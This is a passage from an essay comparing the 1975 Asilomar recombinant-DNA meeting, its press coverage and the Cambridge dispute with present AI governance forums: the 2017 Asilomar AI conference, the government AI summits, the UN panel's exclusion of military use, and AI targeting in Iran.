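- Robert Cooke of the *Boston Globe* attended a 1977 meeting on the hazards of *E. coli* and reported that the scientists there wanted more testing. A month later the *New York Times* covered the same meeting under the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare, After All".
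- Judith Randal led a story with continuing concerns about regulation on a day when other reporters led with a medical breakthrough.
- David Perlman of the *San Francisco Chronicle* complained of a "double standard", because scientists made journalists wait for formal publication but released unpublished results themselves when they wanted to influence Congress.

The journalists may all have been good reporters before Asilomar, but several days of listening to experts disagree would have helped them assess later claims that the experts were unanimous.

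*Time*'s *Doomsday* gives a very different account, in which newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA "erupted with scare headlines" after the meeting. Both accounts could be right, because Goodell was describing the specialists who had attended, while *Time* was describing newspapers in general, most of which had nobody there.

### Cambridge, 1976

Favourable reports from Asilomar did not settle the matter with the public. Kennedy held his first hearings two months after the meeting, and Science for the People noted that many towns likely to host the research had joined the debate, putting molecular biology on local front pages for the first time. The best-known dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. Goodell says observers credited a *Boston Phoenix* article of 8 June 1976 with starting it. The *Phoenix*, an alternative weekly that had sent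 nobody to Asilomar, objected to the lack of public involvement in Harvard's decisions about the research.

Harvard was planning to renovate a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at a higher level of safety. *Cambridge Once Fought Harvard's DNA Research. Now There's a Play About It* (Shugart, 2026) describes the city council's hearing on 23 June, when hundreds of people filled City Hall and stayed until about two in the morning. Residents worried that researchers would carry bacteria out of the building and spread disease. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, feared that the professors would create a "monster", and protesters chanted "No recombination without representation". Research stopped for six months while the city devised its own rules.

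The city gave the question to a panel of residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The board heard evidence from both sides and in December 1976 issued guidelines that let the research go ahead under the NIH's rules with some extra local safeguards. The city then passed an ordinance regulating the work. *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (LeMoult, 2026) reports that people now regard the hearings as a model of public participation in scientific decisions.

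Cambridge is an imperfect test of what press coverage could achieve, because the city had been quarrelling with Harvard for decades and many residents already thought the university made its decisions in secret. A town without that history might have been calmer. But the protesters objected to who made the decision as well as to the germs, and praise for the scientists' conduct at Asilomar could not resolve the first objection. The outcome also suggests that public involvement need not be ruinous. Harvard's researchers lost six months, nearly as long as the original moratorium, but the residents on the board reached a conclusion close to the scientists' own.

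### The press rules in 2025

The organisers of the 2025 anniversary meeting kept a softer version of the embargo. According to Stevens and Newman, writing just before the meeting opened, journalists had to register and identify themselves, and the organisers encouraged them not to publish until it ended. Members of the public could visit historical displays in the chapel, or stand in small groups outside the workshop rooms while younger participants told them about the issues.

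The 2025 rules were stricter in one respect, because participants could declare any working discussion off the record. In 1975 a speaker could have the organisers' tape stopped, but the embargo only delayed publication, so Rogers could eventually print the clash between Watson and Singer. Under the 2025 rules, participants could have kept that clash out of print permanently.

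## AI meetings and the limits of the comparison

Writers on AI who cite Asilomar as a model usually point to the moratorium and the safety rules, while those who cite it as a warning usually point to the agenda and the guest list.

### Admirers and critics

The meeting's admirers favour different AI policies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, cites the 1975 meeting as evidence that scientists "may voluntarily agree to research prohibitions". *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025), which favours industry guidelines with a few targeted laws, cites it as an example of self-regulation that gave laboratories worldwide their safety procedures. It adds that the scientists wrote their rulebook "in collaboration with government observers and ethicists". That description is generous, since Dworkin recalled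 that the drafters never asked the lawyers for help.

The moratorium was back in the news in October 2026, when some leaders of the AI industry were calling for a slowdown. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Fountain (2026) described the difficulty as a collective action problem: "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does". A day later, the radio programme Here & Now discussed the same question in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (KASU, 2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), researchers at OpenAI had already signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

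The 1975 moratorium is a useful precedent for a pause. Grace found that everyone observed it, including scientists who disagreed with it. The scientists had stopped work seven months before the meeting, so the precedent holds even if the critics are right about the meeting and its agenda.

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) applies the criticism to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI applications should not cross. Metzinger says industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" had the red lines removed. Green likens their removal to the exclusion of controversial subjects at Asilomar.

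The two cases are only loosely alike, because Baltimore ruled subjects out before anyone could discuss them, whereas the European group commissioned its red lines and then dropped them. The plasmid group's call for a weapons treaty, which the organisers left out of the published statement, is a closer match, but Green does not mention it. Green's account of the European group also relies on Metzinger, who lost the argument.

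*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) discusses a 2017 AI conference that borrowed the Asilomar name. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held the invitation-only meeting at Asilomar that January as a sequel to one in Puerto Rico in 2015. It produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan argue that the process shut out the public, let the people who build the technology define the terms of debate, and strengthened industry's control. They list prominent critics of AI companies who were absent, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender.

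Their complaint about access is stronger than any complaint about forbidden subjects. The 2017 conference had sessions on how to automate work without leaving people short of income or purpose, and on how to update international treaties. The fourteenth principle is that AI should benefit as many people as possible, and the eighteenth is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. The institute had published an open letter against AI weapons in 2015. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes the letter's comparison of AI researchers with the chemists and biologists who have "no interest in building chemical or biological weapons". So the 2017 organisers took up weapons, a subject the 1975 organisers had refused. They also published the schedule and all the talks, whereas the 1975 organisers published no proceedings.

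Blue and Hogan themselves point out that the two meetings narrowed the discussion in opposite directions. The biologists kept to laboratory hazards they understood. Blue and Hogan argue that the AI conference dwelt on distant threats to human existence and neglected harms researchers had already documented, such as surveillance and discrimination. A change that would correct one agenda would therefore make the other worse.

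Grace was more interested in whether efforts to make AI safe had a successful precedent than in who set the agenda. But she adds that worries about weapons and human genetic engineering may have contributed to the broad concern that helped bring about the 1975 meeting. If so, the organisers benefited from fears they then declined to discuss. She also reports that scientists tried an Asilomar-like process for stem-cell research, which apparently failed because the controversial issues were not scientific. Much of the argument over military AI is not about scientific issues either.

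### What the AI summits discussed

Governments began their own series of meetings in November 2023, when Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. South Korea followed in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces how the agenda widened after Bletchley. The summits' names also changed, from "Safety" to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in India.

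| Meeting | Main scope | Military use | Who gains and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Laboratory safety | Ruled out on the first morning | Left out |
| Asilomar AI conference, 2017 | Long-term risks and benefits of AI, with sessions on economics and law | A principle against an arms race | Sessions on automation and a principle of shared benefit |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Risks from the most advanced AI | A separate series of summits, REAIM, began the same year | Outside the main focus |
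| Paris, 2025 | Benefits, inclusion and the public interest, with safety as one theme | A separate declaration on human control of weapons | Digital divides, jobs and market concentration |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, from 2025 | Evidence about civilian AI and how to govern it | Excluded in the founding resolution | Digital divides and gaps in computing capacity |

Governments have included weapons in AI diplomacy, but they have mostly discussed them in separate meetings. The Netherlands and South Korea started one such series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in 2023. Its third summit slipped from September 2025 to February 2026.

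The Paris summit had a wide agenda, yet sixty-two states, the African Union and the European Union signed its final declaration. This counts against the claim that a wide agenda prevents agreement, although Bruun and colleagues do not compare the summit with 1975. People who cared most about advanced AI thought the summit had given up too much for this breadth. Yoshua Bengio, who had led a major international report on AI safety, did not get to present it in the official programme, and companies had no clear opportunity to report on the safety commitments they had made in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute urged states not to sign. Others were glad that the summit had addressed the energy consumption of large models and their poor performance outside the English-speaking world.

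This gives some support to the 1975 organisers' narrow agenda. Agreement on many subjects may leave less detail on the one that needs rules, and the biologists had to produce detailed rules. But breadth alone does not explain why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. Observers attributed the American refusal to the new administration's hostility to regulation, while Britain cited national security and "global governance".

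Participants in weapons talks also argue over scope. A group of government experts has worked since 2017 on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. China, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the few states that insist on keeping the word "lethal", because it is in the group's mandate. Most others want to delete it, partly because it could create a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage objects. Bruun and colleagues think such "seemingly technical disagreements" come from states' interests in how broad or narrow the work should be. Wright makes a similar argument about 1975, that the choice of subject also settles who has power over it, though in the weapons talks the participants are contesting that choice openly.

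### The UN's non-military limit

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricted both to "the non-military domain".

Negotiators tightened this restriction over successive drafts. The second revision used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which the two bodies came (UN, 2025). The third revision, published on 24 June, added that the resolution itself did not cover military AI (UN, 2025), a change that Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* highlighted at the time. The fourth, in July, extended the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue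 would do (UN, 2025).

The Assembly gave no reason in the resolution. One likely explanation is the way the UN divides its work. The parent agreement covered only civilian matters, and the UN already had the expert group on autonomous weapons. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Assembly first took up military AI more generally in 2024. The resolution it passed that December, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, in turn does not cover civilian AI.

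Negotiators may also have wanted to avoid a fight. The Assembly adopted the civilian resolution without a vote. That November, a resolution on military AI passed in its disarmament committee by 166 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voting against. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American objection that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

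If the UN's narrow mandate was meant to keep the United States involved, it failed. The American government rejected the whole initiative the day before the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, again objecting to centralised control, and did not attend. The UN therefore lacked the support of the country where many of the leading AI companies are based, whereas Baltimore's narrow agenda in 1975 at least helped to produce rules that the main funder adopted the next day. This comparison is an inference, since the negotiators' motives are not on record.

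### Targeting in Iran

The war in Iran shows what the limit excludes. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used the AI-based Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the US-Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. This alone does not establish how far officers relied on the system, because helping to identify a target is different from choosing it.

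Whether military AI protects or endangers civilians is also unsettled. Bruun and colleagues summarise a 2025 report by the UN secretary-general in which some states saw potential for it to protect civilians, and states expected greater precision and fewer errors than humans make. The report also listed dangers, including less time for targeting decisions and loss of human control.

The war did come up when governments and other organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the first UN exchange on military AI, and Maven was among the examples. Many participants worried that faster targeting left less time for informed human judgement. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge, but participants reached no consensus. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

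Less than three weeks later, the Global Dialogue held its first full meeting in the same city. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The meeting's mandate excluded the use of AI in the war.

Some questions belong in both meetings, such as whether people trust a machine's recommendation too readily, which matters in a hospital or a police station as well as in a targeting cell. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* includes policing and healthcare among the Dialogue's concerns, yet the Panel's mandate keeps it from assessing how American forces used AI in Iran. A company can also sell much the same model to civilian and military customers, and neither resolution covers both sides of its business.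 A speaker at a UN event described in HCSS's *Responsible by Design* similarly urged officials responsible for AI and those responsible for nuclear weapons policy to understand the risks where their subjects meet.

Lifting the limit would probably not have settled how much the targeting in Iran depended on AI. The Pentagon presumably holds much of the evidence, and a panel that summarises existing research cannot make the Pentagon release it. As with the Soviet delegates in 1975, putting the subject on the agenda would not have made a government change its conduct. But it might have brought more ministers into the discussion and allowed the Panel's experts to set out what is known and what is missing.

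A meeting can include a subject on its agenda and still neglect the most awkward part of it. The Dialogue's mandate includes digital divides and the social and economic effects of AI. But Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticizes participants for discussing development in a way that obscured "which actors — and what kind of capital" benefit from the technology. It adds that neither the Dialogue nor the Panel's report paid much attention to who was causing the harms.

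### Companies, funders and secrecy

Most of the biologists in 1975 worked for universities and public institutes, whereas many leading AI researchers work for companies, some of which sell to armed forces. Green recounts that Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which today's system grew, after employees objected. By Green's account, the company then wrote ethical guidelines and several years later aggressively pursued new defence contracts. Blue and Hogan quote Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for publicly funded scientists to lead the way.

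This difference strengthens the lesson about money. The undisclosed interest at Asilomar was a single patent application, whereas a large proportion of the experts at an AI meeting may have salaries or shares that depend on the outcome. The UN has dealt with this better than Berg's committee did. Candidates for its Panel must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after they are appointed. No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation.

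AI also has no equivalent of the NIH, which could make Asilomar's rules a condition of its grants. Grace notes that companies followed the resulting guidelines too, apparently because of social pressure, but they had far less at stake than AI companies do now. Axios calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. The nearest thing to common rules in Europe is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. By January 2026 most major Western developers had signed it, but Meta had refused, xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had signed.

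AI has no single funder, which weakens the case for copying Asilomar's narrow agenda. The 1975 organisers could argue that they had to leave out weapons and ethics to get rules that would take effect. An AI summit that leaves out the same subjects may produce only a declaration. But governments can legislate, and a regulator with real powers, such as the European Commission, might have good reason to take on one subject at a time.

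Differences in secrecy, however, weaken the parallel. In 1975 the Soviet weapons programme was hidden, and hardly anyone outside it could have raised it at the meeting, whereas diplomats in Geneva could discuss Maven by name. A civilian AI meeting that excludes military use therefore conceals much less than the silence at Asilomar did. Even so, outsiders can know that an army uses a system and still know little about how well it worked.

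The greatest difference from Asilomar may be that other forums now discuss the subjects that an AI meeting excludes. Berg's committee did not refer weapons to any other body, whereas military AI is discussed at the REAIM summits, in the expert group on autonomous weapons and, since June 2026, in the UN exchange. An exclusion from an AI meeting therefore matters less than whether the other forum has the right people and any power to act. The present arrangement does badly on this measure. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think that the Geneva exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, but they expect difficulty because the existing initiatives are fragmented and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.
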